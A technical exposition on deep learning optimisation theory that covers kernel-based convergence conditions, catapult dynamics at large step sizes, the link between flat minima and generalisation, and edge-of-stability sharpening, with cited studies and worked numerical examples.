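The inequality does not rule out bad stationary points where K has a zero eigenvalue. All the traps in the small examples are of this kind. K is zero at the saddles of ab and abc, and along the half-line of bad minima of ab². On the downhill path of abc that does not lead to a minimum, K shrinks roughly like 2/k. The bad minima that Ding and colleagues constructed must also have a singular kernel when the loss is squared error. Conversely, Liu and colleagues show that wherever K is singular, some choice of targets violates the condition.

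Liu and colleagues argue that this excludes very little of the weight space. A typical n-by-p matrix with p larger than n has full rank, and the points where J lacks full rank should form a set with p - n + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole space. In the two-weight network, this set is a single point, the origin. With a million weights and 1,000 examples, it should have 999,001 fewer dimensions than the whole space.

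But this count assumes that the gradients have no special structure, and in neural networks they often do. For u = ab², the count predicts that K is singular only at a point, but K is singular on the whole line b = 0. A single ReLU neuron has zero gradient for all weights that switch it off, which make up half of the weight space. Even a thin set can matter, because gradient flow on ab² ends on the line b = 0 from about 30 per cent of random starts. Where K is not singular, its smallest eigenvalue may still be so small that the guarantee is useless.

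The argument also requires at least as many weights as examples, since otherwise K is singular everywhere. This requirement excludes the teacher-student loss, which averages over infinitely many inputs. For large models trained on enormous datasets, Liu and colleagues propose a relaxed condition that needs to hold only while the loss is above some threshold. Gradient descent then provably reaches the threshold, but the landscape below it can have any shape.

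### Why the loss is not convex even near its minima

With fewer weights than examples, minima are usually isolated points, and the loss is convex near each one. With more weights than examples, the zero-loss points usually form a continuous curve or surface, and Liu and colleagues show that this normally makes the loss non-convex in every neighbourhood of every global minimum.

They argue that if a loss were convex near a solution, the straight segment between any two nearby solutions would also consist of solutions. This fails when the solutions form a curved set. On the curve ab = 1, the points (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.909) both have zero loss, but at their midpoint ab is about 1.002, so the loss there is positive.

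The Hessian leads to the same conclusion. At a zero-loss point, the residual part vanishes and the Gauss-Newton part has at least p - n zero eigenvalues. A short distance away, the residuals are nonzero, so the residual part returns, and in most of those p - n directions the Gauss-Newton part has almost no positive curvature to offset it. On the diagonal a = b of the two-weight network, one eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is 1 - a², which is negative for any a above 1 and about -0.10 at (1.05, 1.05). The linearised model avoids this problem because its solutions form a straight line and its Hessian has no residual part.

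*Fit without fear* (2021) concludes that the analysis of overparameterised systems cannot be based on convexity, even local convexity. The original Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition and the PL* condition both allow curved sets of minima. The original compares the squared gradient norm with the gap between the loss and its minimum value, so checking it at a point requires knowing that minimum. PL* uses the loss itself instead of the gap, so checking it at a point requires only the gradient and the loss there.

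The condition requires only that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above a fixed positive number, so the model need not be nearly linear. For example, applying a non-linear function φ to the output multiplies each entry K_ij by φ'(u_i) φ'(u_j). If the slope of φ is always at least rho in absolute value, the smallest eigenvalue is at least rho² times its value without φ. In the earlier example of a logistic output, the kernel shrank a lot but remained positive, so the guarantee still holds at a slower rate. Liu and colleagues therefore stress that exponential convergence does not require a nearly constant kernel.

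Their theorem for wide networks nevertheless starts from the nearly constant kernel of the network without φ and then accounts for φ. They call near-constancy a "powerful, if somewhat crude" tool. The general argument covers models that are far from linear, but each model still needs its own proof that the smallest eigenvalue stays positive.

The PL* condition can also fail near global minima, where one would most like it to hold. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, showed that the teacher-student loss is strongly convex near its global minima if student and teacher have the same number of neurons. With any extra neurons, both convexity and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality fail there, even though extra neurons make training more successful in practice. In most directions around a minimum, however, the gradient still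 points reliably away from it, and they use this weaker property to prove an optimisation guarantee.

### What the theorem leaves open

Ma reads the neural tangent kernel theorems as combining three claims: the loss is nearly convex in a small neighbourhood of the starting point, this neighbourhood contains a point with zero loss, and gradient descent reaches such a point without leaving the neighbourhood.

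The loss can be close to convex without contradicting the result of Liu and colleagues. In the wide version of the two-weight network, with m pairs of weights, no eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is below -|r|/√m. With 10,000 neurons and a residual of size 1, the most negative curvature possible is -0.01, while K is about 2. The loss is still not convex, but its negative curvature is too weak to impede training.

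The neighbourhood is small compared with the scale of the weights. With 10,000 neurons and standard Gaussian weights, the weight vector starts about 141 from the origin and moves 0.71, or half a per cent of that distance. The origin is still a strict saddle, with 10,000 directions of negative curvature. The saddle remains in wider networks, but training starts farther from it. Sun and colleagues call this kind of proof an avoidance argument, as opposed to one in which gradient descent reaches bad points and escapes them.

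The theorem is equally compatible with bad local minima. Du and colleagues give the smooth activation log(1 + exp(z)) as an example for their deep-network theorem, and Ding and colleagues constructed bad local minima at any width for a set of activations that includes it. A wide network with this activation can therefore have bad minima that gradient descent from a random start almost never reaches.

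How the global minima connect is another open question. Sun and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained a 164-layer residual network on the image dataset CIFAR-100 from three random starts. The loss rose sharply along the straight lines between the three solutions, but a curved path of almost constant loss joined two of them. In a linearised model, any two zero-loss solutions are joined by a straight line of zero-loss solutions, so there would be no barrier. (The three runs also linearise at different points, so no single linearised model describes them all.)

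In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (-1, -1) are both global minima, but every path between them passes through u = 0, where the loss is 1/2. With two pairs of weights, rotating the vectors (a_1, a_2) and (b_1, b_2) together through half a turn leaves the prediction unchanged, so the corresponding solutions are connected at zero loss. Width therefore improves the landscape by connecting these minima, but for a reason unrelated to the kernel.

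Finally, the theorem doesn't distinguish between zero-loss points. The two-weight network reaches a minimum with sharpness 9.2 when it starts at (3, 0), and one with sharpness 2 when it starts at (0.5, 0.5). Showing that flat and sharp minima perform differently on new data would require a separate argument.

### The case for ignoring the rest of the landscape

It is unfair to fault the kernel proof for leaving all this out, because results about the whole landscape often gave no guarantee for gradient descent. Deep linear networks, for example, have no bad local minima, but they have non-strict saddles, and Sun and colleagues note that escaping saddles of fourth or higher order is NP-hard in general. Gradient descent can also be slow. *Optimization for deep learning* (Sun, 2019) cites a proof that, for a product of L single weights, it can take time exponential in L even though the loss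 has no bad local minima.

By contrast, the kernel argument guarantees that gradient descent from a random start reaches zero loss at a known rate, for arbitrary targets. It doesn't require the loss to be well behaved anywhere outside the ball. A bad minimum that the path never approaches doesn't affect whether training from such a start succeeds.

The kernel proofs required much wider networks. The results on bad basins need only one layer with n neurons, where n is the number of training examples, while an early kernel proof for deep networks that Sun cites needs on the order of n^24 neurons in every layer. With 1,000 examples, that means 1,000 neurons in one layer compared with about 10^72 in every layer. Later kernel proofs narrowed the gap enormously, but they still have to show that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays positive along the training path. Sun considers both approaches incomplete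 because landscape analysis doesn't cover the path that the algorithm takes, and kernel analysis leaves out what happens when the weights move far from their starting values.

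## What happens when the step size is too large for the linear model?

The linearised model's kernel is frozen, so training diverges if the step size eta exceeds 2/lambda_max, where lambda_max is the largest eigenvalue of the initial kernel K(0). Real networks often don't diverge at such step sizes. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that the loss first rises sharply and then falls, while the kernel shrinks until the step size is no longer too large. They call this the catapult effect.

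### Exact equations for one example

Their simplest model is the wide version of the two-weight network,

u = (1/√m)(a_1 b_1 + ... + a_m b_m),

trained on a single example with target 0. The residual is then u itself, the loss is u²/2, and the kernel is the single number K = (1/m)(a_1² + b_1² + ... + a_m² + b_m²). If c stands for eta u/√m, one step of gradient descent replaces a_p by a_p - c b_p, and b_p by b_p - c a_p.

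The product of the two new weights is (1 + c²) a_p b_p - c(a_p² + b_p²). Adding these products up over all m pairs and dividing by √m gives the new prediction:

u(k+1) = (1 - eta K + eta² u²/m) u.

The squares of the new weights add up to (1 + c²)(a_p² + b_p²) - 4c a_p b_p, which gives the new kernel:

K(k+1) = K + (eta u²/m)(eta K - 4).

The right-hand sides use the values of u and K at step k. Both equations are exact and contain no individual weights, so two numbers, u and K, describe the training of all 2m weights.

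The linearised model updates the prediction u by u(k+1) = (1 - eta K)u, with K fixed. It drops two terms that come from the model Hessian, both of which contain u²/m. While u is of order 1, these terms are of order 1/m, so a network of large width m behaves like its linearisation. They matter once u grows to order √m, which happens soon if the prediction diverges.

### A run that should diverge

For a network with a width of 1,000, an initial kernel of 2 and an initial prediction of 1, a step size of 1.5 gives a stability threshold 2/eta of 1.33, well below the kernel.

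| Step | Prediction u | Loss | Kernel K | Loss of the linearised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | -2.00 | 2.0 | 1.999 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.97 | 7.9 | 1.993 | 8 |
| 3 | -7.76 | 30.1 | 1.969 | 32 |
| 4 | 14.10 | 99.4 | 1.874 | 128 |
| 5 | -19.23 | 184.9 | 1.519 | 512 |
| 6 | 8.59 | 36.9 | 0.565 | 2,048 |
| 7 | 2.74 | 3.8 | 0.215 | 8,192 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 1.8 | 0.174 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.6 | 0.142 | 524,288 |

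The two models are nearly identical for the first three steps. Each step roughly doubles the prediction and reverses its sign, and the first step lowers the kernel by only 0.0015. By step 4 the prediction is large enough that a single step lowers the kernel by 0.35.

The loss peaks at step 5, when the kernel is 1.52 and still above the threshold. The kernel term alone would multiply the prediction by -1.28 at the next step, increasing the error by another 28 per cent. But the term eta² u²/m has reached 0.83, and adding it changes the multiplier to -0.45. The same step reduces the kernel to 0.56. From then on the run is stable, and the kernel settles near 0.12.

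The residual part of the loss Hessian, which the kernel analysis omits, has eigenvalues of size |u|/√m. They grow from 0.03 at the start to 0.61 at step 5. The missing curvature is negligible at first but becomes comparable to the kernel just as the linearised model fails.

In this run, the loss goes to zero even though K falls to about 6 per cent of its initial value. The kernel convergence proof does not apply here because it assumes that K stays above half its initial value.

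In this model K is the squared length of the weight vector divided by m, so the catapult lowers K by shrinking this vector, whose length falls from about 45 to 11. At zero loss the sharpness equals K, so the run ends at a minimum with sharpness 0.12. From the same starting point, a step size of 0.5 leads to a minimum with sharpness close to 2.

### Three ranges of step size

The sign of eta K - 4 determines whether the kernel grows or shrinks. If eta is below 2/K(0), the error shrinks from the start, and the kernel of a wide network hardly changes. Between 2/K(0) and 4/K(0), the error grows at first, but the kernel can only fall. Because the kernel is a sum of squares and cannot become negative, the prediction cannot grow indefinitely. Above 4/K(0), the kernel grows whenever there is an error, which makes the instability worse, and training diverges. In the example, the two limits are 1 and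 2. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the three ranges the lazy, catapult and divergent phases.

Training is slow when the step size is close to the lower limit, 2/K(0). Bahri and colleagues note that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss grows like 1/|eta - 2/K(0)| as the step size approaches this limit from either side. If the kernel stays at 2, as it does at infinite width, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 114 steps at a step size of 0.99 and about 1,150 at 0.999.

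With many training examples, the error grows fastest along the top eigenvector of the kernel and soon lies almost entirely in that direction. The same two equations then hold approximately, with the largest eigenvalue in place of K. (When the loss is an average over the examples, as in these experiments, the kernel carries the same division by their number.)

The lower limit of 2/lambda_max carries over to real networks better than the upper limit of 4/lambda_max. Lewkowycz and colleagues could train ReLU networks at step sizes up to about 12/lambda_max, a value fitted to experiments, while the limit for tanh networks was close to 4/lambda_max. They suggest that ReLU networks may have some additional way of reducing their curvature. With a momentum of 0.9, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, the kernel of a ReLU network changed even at half the critical step size.

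### Why infinite width hides the catapult

If kernels stay constant in infinitely wide networks, it may seem that the catapult should disappear as networks widen. Whether it does depends on how long they train. Let x = u/√m. The two equations become

x(k+1) = (1 - eta K + eta² x²)x and K(k+1) = K + eta x²(eta K - 4),

and the width has dropped out. It affects only the starting value of x, which is 1/√m in the example. Quadrupling the width halves this value, and since each early step roughly doubles x, the spike comes one step later. At a width of about a billion, the loss peaks at step 15 instead of step 5, and the kernel falls by almost the same amount. The peak itself is proportional to the width, so it is now about 190 million.

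If the number of steps instead stays at 5, the kernel drops to 1.52 at width 1,000 but is still 1.9999995 at width one billion. For any fixed number of steps, the change in the kernel goes to zero as the width goes to infinity, leaving only the diverging linear model. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the logarithm of the width, the catapult still occurs in the limit. The theorems on constant kernels apply to a fixed number of steps, while Lewkowycz and colleagues let the number grow with the width.

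They also point out that adding finitely many corrections in powers of 1/m to the linear model cannot reproduce the catapult, because all the terms become equally large. A quadratic model, which expands in the weights instead, can reproduce it. Since log m is small at any practical width, they expect the catapult within the first 100 steps or so.

After the catapult, a wide network is again nearly linear around its new weights. Lewkowycz and colleagues linearised a one-hidden-layer ReLU network after 10 steps and found that the linear version matched the real network's accuracy at step sizes up to 4/lambda_max. So a linear model can describe most of such a run if it is expanded around weights reached after the catapult.

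### Experiments on image classifiers

Lewkowycz and colleagues treated the limits as predictions for realistic networks. One was a fully connected ReLU network with three hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on MNIST, for which 2/lambda_max was 6.25. Another was a Wide ResNet, a widened convolutional network with shortcut connections, trained on CIFAR-10, for which 2/lambda_max was 0.18. Both were trained with squared loss and random batches, without momentum.

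When the step size eta was below 2/lambda_max, the kernel's largest eigenvalue stayed constant early in training. When eta was between 2/lambda_max and 4/lambda_max, the eigenvalue fell below 2/eta, although in the Wide ResNet it rose first. The loss spike lasted fewer than 10 steps. Both networks still trained at step sizes above 4/lambda_max, and 12/lambda_max (37.5 and 1.08 for the two networks) was a good predictor of the step size at which training would fail.

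Test accuracy is hard to compare across step sizes because smaller steps move the parameters less far in the same number of steps. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,024 images, 2/lambda_max was about 0.14 and 12/lambda_max was about 0.84. After 12,000 steps, the best accuracy came from a step size between these values, close to the upper one.

A second comparison fixed the number of steps times the step size at 3,360, which gives 24,000 steps at a step size of 0.14 but only 4,800 at 0.7. Every run then continued for 4,800 steps at a step size of 0.035, so that all runs ended with the same amount of noise from the random batches. The best initial step size was still above 0.14. Smaller steps gave higher training accuracy, so the advantage of the larger steps did not come from fitting the training images better.

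A convolutional network without shortcuts, trained on the same dataset, gave a different result in the equal-time comparison. Large step sizes again did best with a fixed number of steps, but with equal time, test accuracy was about the same at every step size at which the network trained at all. Lewkowycz and colleagues also found no correlation between accuracy and the kernel's largest eigenvalue in the equal-time comparison. They used only one random initialisation for most experiments, though they report little variation between initialisations.

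### Catapults with random batches

Full-batch gradient descent at a fixed step size usually produces a single early catapult, while training on random batches often produces repeated loss spikes. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, argue that these spikes are catapults too. Each batch has its own kernel and therefore its own critical step size, so a step size that is safe for one batch can be too large for the next.

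A shallow network was trained on 128 images from CIFAR-10 in batches of 32. At a step size of 0.1, below the critical value of every batch, the loss fell steadily. At 0.8, above the critical value of some batches, it spiked repeatedly. In 97 per cent of the steps at which the loss rose, the step size exceeded the current batch's critical value. The figure was 96 per cent for a five-layer fully connected network and 95 per cent for a convolutional one. The loss therefore rarely rose unless the step size exceeded the batch's critical value, but these percentages don't measure how often exceeding it made the loss rise.

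Zhu and colleagues also split the loss by kernel eigenvector. With random batches, the spikes in deep networks appeared almost entirely along the top eigenvector, while the rest of the loss kept falling with only small oscillations. This explains why the total loss returns so quickly to its earlier level: the spike does not undo progress in the other directions. The kernel's largest eigenvalue dropped at each spike and mostly rose or stayed level in between. (Why sharpness rises during training is a separate question.)

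In full-batch training, raising the step size after each catapult could trigger another. Training eventually converged at step sizes that would have made it diverge if used from the start.

Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved when to expect spikes in the wide two-weight network with batches of one example. If the example has input s and target 0, one step multiplies u by about 1 - eta K s². Over many steps these random factors multiply, so what matters is the average of

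log|1 - eta K s²|

over the examples. If the average is positive, a large spike is almost certain. If it is negative but some examples have eta K s² above 2, a spike needs an unlucky run of examples.

In one case, eta K is 0.4 and the input is 1 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. A full-batch step multiplies the prediction by -0.68, so the error shrinks. Single-example steps multiply it by 0.6 or -2.6, and the average logarithm of the factor's absolute value is 0.076, so the loss eventually spikes. In another case, a full-batch step multiplies the prediction by about -1.24, which leads to a catapult, but the average logarithm for single-example steps is -0.18, so a large spike is not guaranteed.

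Even spikes that happen only by chance can be fairly common, because their probability falls only as a power of the width. For a dataset of three inputs and a width of 10^12, Gess and Heydecker estimate the probability of a spike at about 25 per cent when K is 3.14/eta. Their formula gives only about 1 per cent when K is 3.95/eta, so higher curvature does not always make spikes more likely. They also prove that a substantial fall in the kernel is exponentially unlikely without a large spike. The proofs cover linear activations and some ReLU networks with a special starting point.

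No one yet knows whether catapults explain the loss spikes that occur in large language model training. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists this as an open problem. Other proposed causes include growing attention scores, which determine how strongly the model weighs each earlier word, and the way the Adam optimiser rescales its steps.

### Cross-entropy changes the mechanism

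A linear model trained with squared loss diverges once the step size is too large. With cross-entropy, the curvature varies with the weights, so even a linear classifier can recover by moving to a flatter region.

Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, illustrate this with the loss exp(-x) y², a valley along the x-axis that flattens as x increases. One step of gradient descent gives

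y(k+1) = (1 - 2 eta exp(-x)) y and x(k+1) = x + eta exp(-x) y².

If the curvature across the valley, 2 exp(-x), is above 2/eta, y jumps from side to side with growing amplitude. As y grows, x increases faster, which flattens the valley until y starts to shrink. Tarmoun and colleagues prove a similar result, with explicit convergence rates, for linear classifiers on symmetric, linearly separable data. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) analyses training on random batches with several classes, at any step size.

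The model Hessian of a linear classifier is zero, so the missing curvature does not cause this recovery. Divergence at step sizes above 2/lambda_max is therefore a property of linearised networks with squared loss, not of all linearised networks.

Non-separable data behave differently. In a study of deep linear networks, Huang and colleagues considered two identical inputs with opposite labels. On these data, a linear classifier with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, converges for step sizes below 8 and fails to reach the minimum for larger ones. They proved that with one hidden layer a catapult exists, meaning that the loss rises and then falls, and the kernel ends up smaller. In this case, the catapult requires the model Hessian. They observed the same behaviour in experiments on a slightly larger non-separable dataset.

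### Do flatter minima generalise better?

Lewkowycz and colleagues conjectured that large steps improve test accuracy because they lead to flatter minima. The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back to the 1990s, and *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) popularised it by reporting that large batches led to sharper minima and worse results on new data. Intuitively, if the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, the shift raises the loss only slightly at a flat minimum.

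High sharpness, measured as the largest Hessian eigenvalue, does not imply poor generalisation, because weights that define the same function can differ greatly in sharpness. Suppose the two-weight network takes an input x and outputs abx. The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) then make the same predictions on all data, but with a training input of 1 their sharpness is 2 and 10,000 respectively. Dinh and colleagues made this argument for ReLU networks in 2017. But training might never reach such lopsided weights, in which case sharpness could still be a useful predictor of generalisation in practice.

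Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested this on networks that ordinary training does reach. They trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 to 99 per cent training accuracy at a range of step sizes, with batches of 100 or 5,000 images. Larger steps lowered sharpness at both batch sizes. With small batches they also improved test accuracy, but with large batches test accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain step size while sharpness kept falling. Some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks of similar sharpness.

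The same pattern appeared with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat minima. It lowered sharpness at every batch size but improved accuracy only at small ones. This is strong evidence that the largest Hessian eigenvalue is not the general cause, at least for this architecture and dataset.

Using a different measure of flatness from Kaur and colleagues does not necessarily make flatness a reliable predictor of generalisation. Adaptive sharpness changes each weight in proportion to its size, so rescaling the weights as in the example above does not affect it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, computed it for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, among other models. Its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Across their experiments, it correlated mainly with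 training settings such as the step size, which helped generalisation in some set-ups and hurt it in others. Researchers are still proposing new measures, such as the one in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), which no reparametrisation can change.

There is no general theoretical guarantee that flat minima generalise well. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that they can generalise poorly even when the loss is smooth and convex. Flat minima do provably generalise in some low-rank matrix recovery problems, but *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) suggests that this may be because they lie close to solutions that are good for another reason. In the synthetic tasks of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), both sharp and flat networks could generalise perfectly.

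Too much flatness can hinder training. *Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that looks for the largest step size at which gradient descent still converges. In some runs on 5,000 images with squared loss, the sharpness fell to its lowest possible value, 2 divided by the number of classes. These runs then stalled for many iterations at nearly stationary points that appear to be saddles, where the training loss was high. Capping the step size let the network pass through slightly sharper regions, and it then reached a low training loss and better test accuracy. The stalled runs had not found minima, so this result does not directly refute the claim about flat minima, but it does mean that minimising sharpness is a poor goal for training.

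Large steps might help by changing what the network learns. Zhu and colleagues measured how closely the input directions that most affect a network's output match those that most affect the true function. On a synthetic dataset of 2,000 examples, reducing the batch size from 2,000 to 5 raised this alignment from 0.81 to 0.95 and lowered the test loss from 0.74 to 0.42. Smaller batches also produced more catapults. When the researchers used a step size 20 times smaller, at which they expected no catapults, batch size made little difference to the test loss.

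This explanation fits the results of Kaur and colleagues better than flatness does, because it allows networks with equal sharpness to generalise differently. But the evidence is still only a correlation, because smaller batches add noise as well as catapults. The benefit also depends on the task. When the true function depended on every input direction, catapults improved neither the alignment nor test performance.

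## Why does the curvature rise to the stability threshold and stay there?

A catapult occurs only when the step size is too large for the network's initial curvature. With smaller steps, the sharpness starts below the stability threshold of 2/eta, but Cohen and colleagues found that it usually climbs to 2/eta and stays close to that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly. They called the climb progressive sharpening and the stage after it the edge of stability.

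### Sharpening in experiments

Their main test network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent. With squared loss and a step size of 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of training, but never reached the threshold of 600.

At a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the loss Hessian, and the oscillations grew as they would on a quadratic loss. At first they were too small to affect the loss, which spiked only after about 215 steps. The loss then began falling again, with many small rises, whereas on a quadratic loss training would have diverged. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

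A further experiment showed that the step size was holding the sharpness down. Cohen and colleagues trained the network at a step size of 2/200, then cut the step size to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped near the new threshold of 300.

They saw the same pattern in convolutional networks, deep linear networks and a Transformer trained on text. The largest rise they reported was in a VGG network trained on all of CIFAR-10, whose sharpness went from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when they followed gradient flow numerically. To stay below the threshold throughout, gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a step size of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, it finished in 329 steps.

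Adjusting the step size to the current sharpness doesn't solve the problem. The tanh network trained more slowly with a step size of 1/sharpness, updated at every step, than with a step size fixed at 1/(initial sharpness), even though the fixed step size often raised the loss.

These results undermine a standard argument for why gradient descent works. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds ℓ along a step, the step lowers the loss by at least

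eta (1 - eta ℓ/2) ‖∇L‖².

This guarantee shrinks to nothing as ℓ approaches 2/eta, which is where these networks spend much of their training. (Convergence proofs for this regime need other tools.)

With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, because confident predictions shrink the factor H_z in the Gauss-Newton part. The kernel's largest eigenvalue kept rising even as the sharpness dropped. Squared loss has no such factor, and Cohen and colleagues point out that in 2020 Kopitkov and Indelman had already seen the kernel's largest eigenvalue rise and level off at 2/eta.

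### Why a constant kernel predicts neither effect

With squared loss, the linearised model has the same sharpness at all weights, so it has no progressive sharpening. It has no edge of stability either, because training converges if the sharpness is below the threshold and diverges if it is above.

Under cross-entropy, the sharpness of a linearised network can change but cannot rise much. With two classes, the factor p(1 - p) is at most 1/4, so the sharpness never exceeds a quarter of the kernel's largest eigenvalue. An untrained classifier predicts probabilities near 0.5, so its sharpness starts close to this limit.

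A large rise therefore requires the model Hessian. In the two-weight network u = ab, gradient flow from a = b = 0.5 first lowers the sharpness from 0.75 to 0.5 and then raises it to 2. The initial sharpness is the curvature along (1, -1), which comes entirely from the residual part and shrinks with the error. Once the prediction passes 0.5, the curvature along (1, 1) is larger than that along (1, -1) and grows with the kernel.

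This example shows that sharpening can happen, but not why it is so common. When the same network starts from (0.5, -0.5), its kernel shrinks to zero. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues still described progressive sharpening as theoretically unexplained.

The constant-kernel theory is at least right that sharpening should disappear in very wide networks. Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2021 with two-hidden-layer tanh networks between 32 and 1,024 neurons wide. They used gradient flow so that instability could not interfere, and trained on cross-entropy from five random initialisations per width. Under the NTK scaling, the ratio of peak to initial sharpness fell as the networks widened, consistent with a limit of 1. Under the standard scaling it also fell, but the data did not show whether it would approach 1. The peak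 sharpness itself fell too, though under the standard scaling it was unclear whether it was still falling between 512 and 1,024 neurons.

Sharpening was stronger in deeper networks and on larger training sets. When a shallow, wide network is trained on a small or easy dataset, the sharpness may rise so little that a stable step size is practical.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training does not diverge at the threshold. Write s for the sharpness and v for the corresponding unit eigenvector, and suppose the weights oscillate along v around a centre w̄, so that w = w̄ + xv and x changes sign at every step. The gradient at w is

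∇L(w̄ + xv) = ∇L(w̄) + x s v + (x²/2) ∇s + terms of order x³.

The second term produces the oscillation. The third comes from the third derivative of the loss, taken twice along v. This derivative equals the gradient of the sharpness because s = v^T ∇²L v. Moving the weights also turns v slightly, but v remains a unit vector, so dv is perpendicular to v and the turn adds 2s v·dv = 0 to the change in s.

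As x alternates in sign, the second term largely cancels over successive steps. The third does not, because x² is positive on both sides. Each step therefore includes a move of

-(eta x²/2) ∇s,

which is itself a gradient descent step on the sharpness. It lowers s by about (eta x²/2) ‖∇s‖², and larger oscillations lower it faster. Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilisation.

For squared loss, differentiating v^T ∇²L v with v held fixed shows where the drift comes from:

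∇s = sum over i of [2(v·∇u_i) H_i v + (v^T H_i v) ∇u_i + r_i ∇(v^T H_i v)].

Every term contains a model Hessian or its derivative. In a linearised model they are all zero, so the drift vanishes and nothing stops the oscillation from growing. (Under cross-entropy, the third derivative of the loss with respect to the scores adds another term, so even a linear classifier can recover.)

The wide two-weight network from the catapult analysis provides a check on the formula. With target 0 and a small error, its sharpness is the kernel K, and ‖∇s‖² is 4K/m. A displacement x along v changes the prediction by u = √K x, so the formula predicts that K falls by 2 eta u²/m per step. The exact equation for K gives the same decrease when eta K = 2.

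### The feedback loop

To follow the sharpness over many steps, let e = s - 2/eta be its excess over the threshold. Damian and colleagues combine the oscillation and the drift into two equations:

x(k+1) = -(1 + eta e(k)) x(k)

e(k+1) = e(k) + eta (c - d x(k)²/2).

Here c = -∇L·∇s is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and d = ‖∇s‖². While x is small, the sharpness rises steadily. Once e is positive, the oscillation grows, and when x² exceeds 2c/d, the sharpness starts to fall. Once it drops below the threshold, the oscillation shrinks, and then the sharpness rises again.

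Suppose the step size is 0.01 and ordinary descent raises the sharpness by 0.01 per step, so c = 1. Suppose also that the oscillation is a hundredth of its balanced size √(2c/d) when the sharpness crosses 200. If we treat the equations as continuous in time, the sharpness peaks at about 202.9 after roughly 300 steps. The oscillation then overshoots to 3.4 times its balanced size, which lowers the sharpness to about 197.1. A smaller initial oscillation leads to a larger overshoot, because the sharpness rises for longer before the oscillation is large enough to reverse the rise.

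The cycle repeats because progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again after each catapult. If c is zero, the sharpness does not rise again, and the cycle stops after one catapult.

The continuous version of these equations is a predator-prey model, in which the oscillation is the predator and excess sharpness is the prey, and its cycles repeat without damping. Damian and colleagues also prove, under conditions they checked on standard networks, that gradient descent stays close to a path that minimises the loss subject to s ≤ 2/eta. They assume that c is positive and that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold, but in practice several are often near it.

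### The central flow

Cohen and colleagues gave up on following each oscillation and asked instead how its centre moves. Averaging the gradient over the oscillation removes the term in x, because x averages to zero. If the average of x² is sigma², and time is measured in steps, the centre follows

dw/dt = -eta [∇L + (sigma²/2) ∇s].

This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness, and the size of the oscillation sets the strength of the penalty. To find it, they used the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/eta. By the chain rule,

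ds/dt = ∇s · dw/dt = eta (c - d sigma²/2).

The sharpness stays constant only if

sigma² = 2c/d = -2 ∇L·∇s/‖∇s‖².

This is the balance point of the feedback loop. If c is negative, ordinary descent already lowers the sharpness, so sigma² is zero and the weights follow gradient flow away from the threshold. The resulting equation is called the central flow.

Substituting sigma² shows that the penalty removes the part of the gradient that lies along ∇s:

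dw/dt = -eta [∇L - (∇L·∇s/‖∇s‖²) ∇s].

The loss along the central flow never rises. It falls at a rate of eta ‖∇L‖² sin²θ, where θ is the angle between ∇L and ∇s. When θ is 120 degrees, for example, this is 75 per cent of the rate under gradient flow from the same weights. A larger step size moves the weights faster, but it now also confines them to a region of lower sharpness.

The central flow also explains part of the measured training loss. The weights oscillate across a valley while their average position moves along its floor. This oscillation raises the average loss by half the curvature times the average squared displacement, sigma². At the stability threshold the curvature is 2/eta, so the extra loss is sigma²/eta. Averaging the weights over many steps, or lowering the learning rate at the end of training, removes much of it.

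When several Hessian eigenvalues reach the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces sigma². Cohen and colleagues require that this matrix describe a possible oscillation, act only along the critical eigenvectors and keep every Hessian eigenvalue from exceeding 2/eta. These conditions determine the matrix uniquely.

One test of the theory used a vision transformer trained with squared loss on part of CIFAR-10 at a step size of 0.01. The top eigenvalue reached the stability threshold of 200 at about step 2,900, and the second reached it at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, while gradient flow moved steadily away from them. When three eigenvalues were at the threshold, the theory predicted the size of the oscillation in each direction, although individual swings looked erratic.

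The match is impressive for a derivation that its authors describe as informal. But the central flow does not explain why the sharpness stops at 2/eta, since the derivation imposes that condition. The central flow also becomes less accurate at very large step sizes and after large loss spikes. Both these spikes and errors in the predicted size of the oscillation are more common with cross-entropy.

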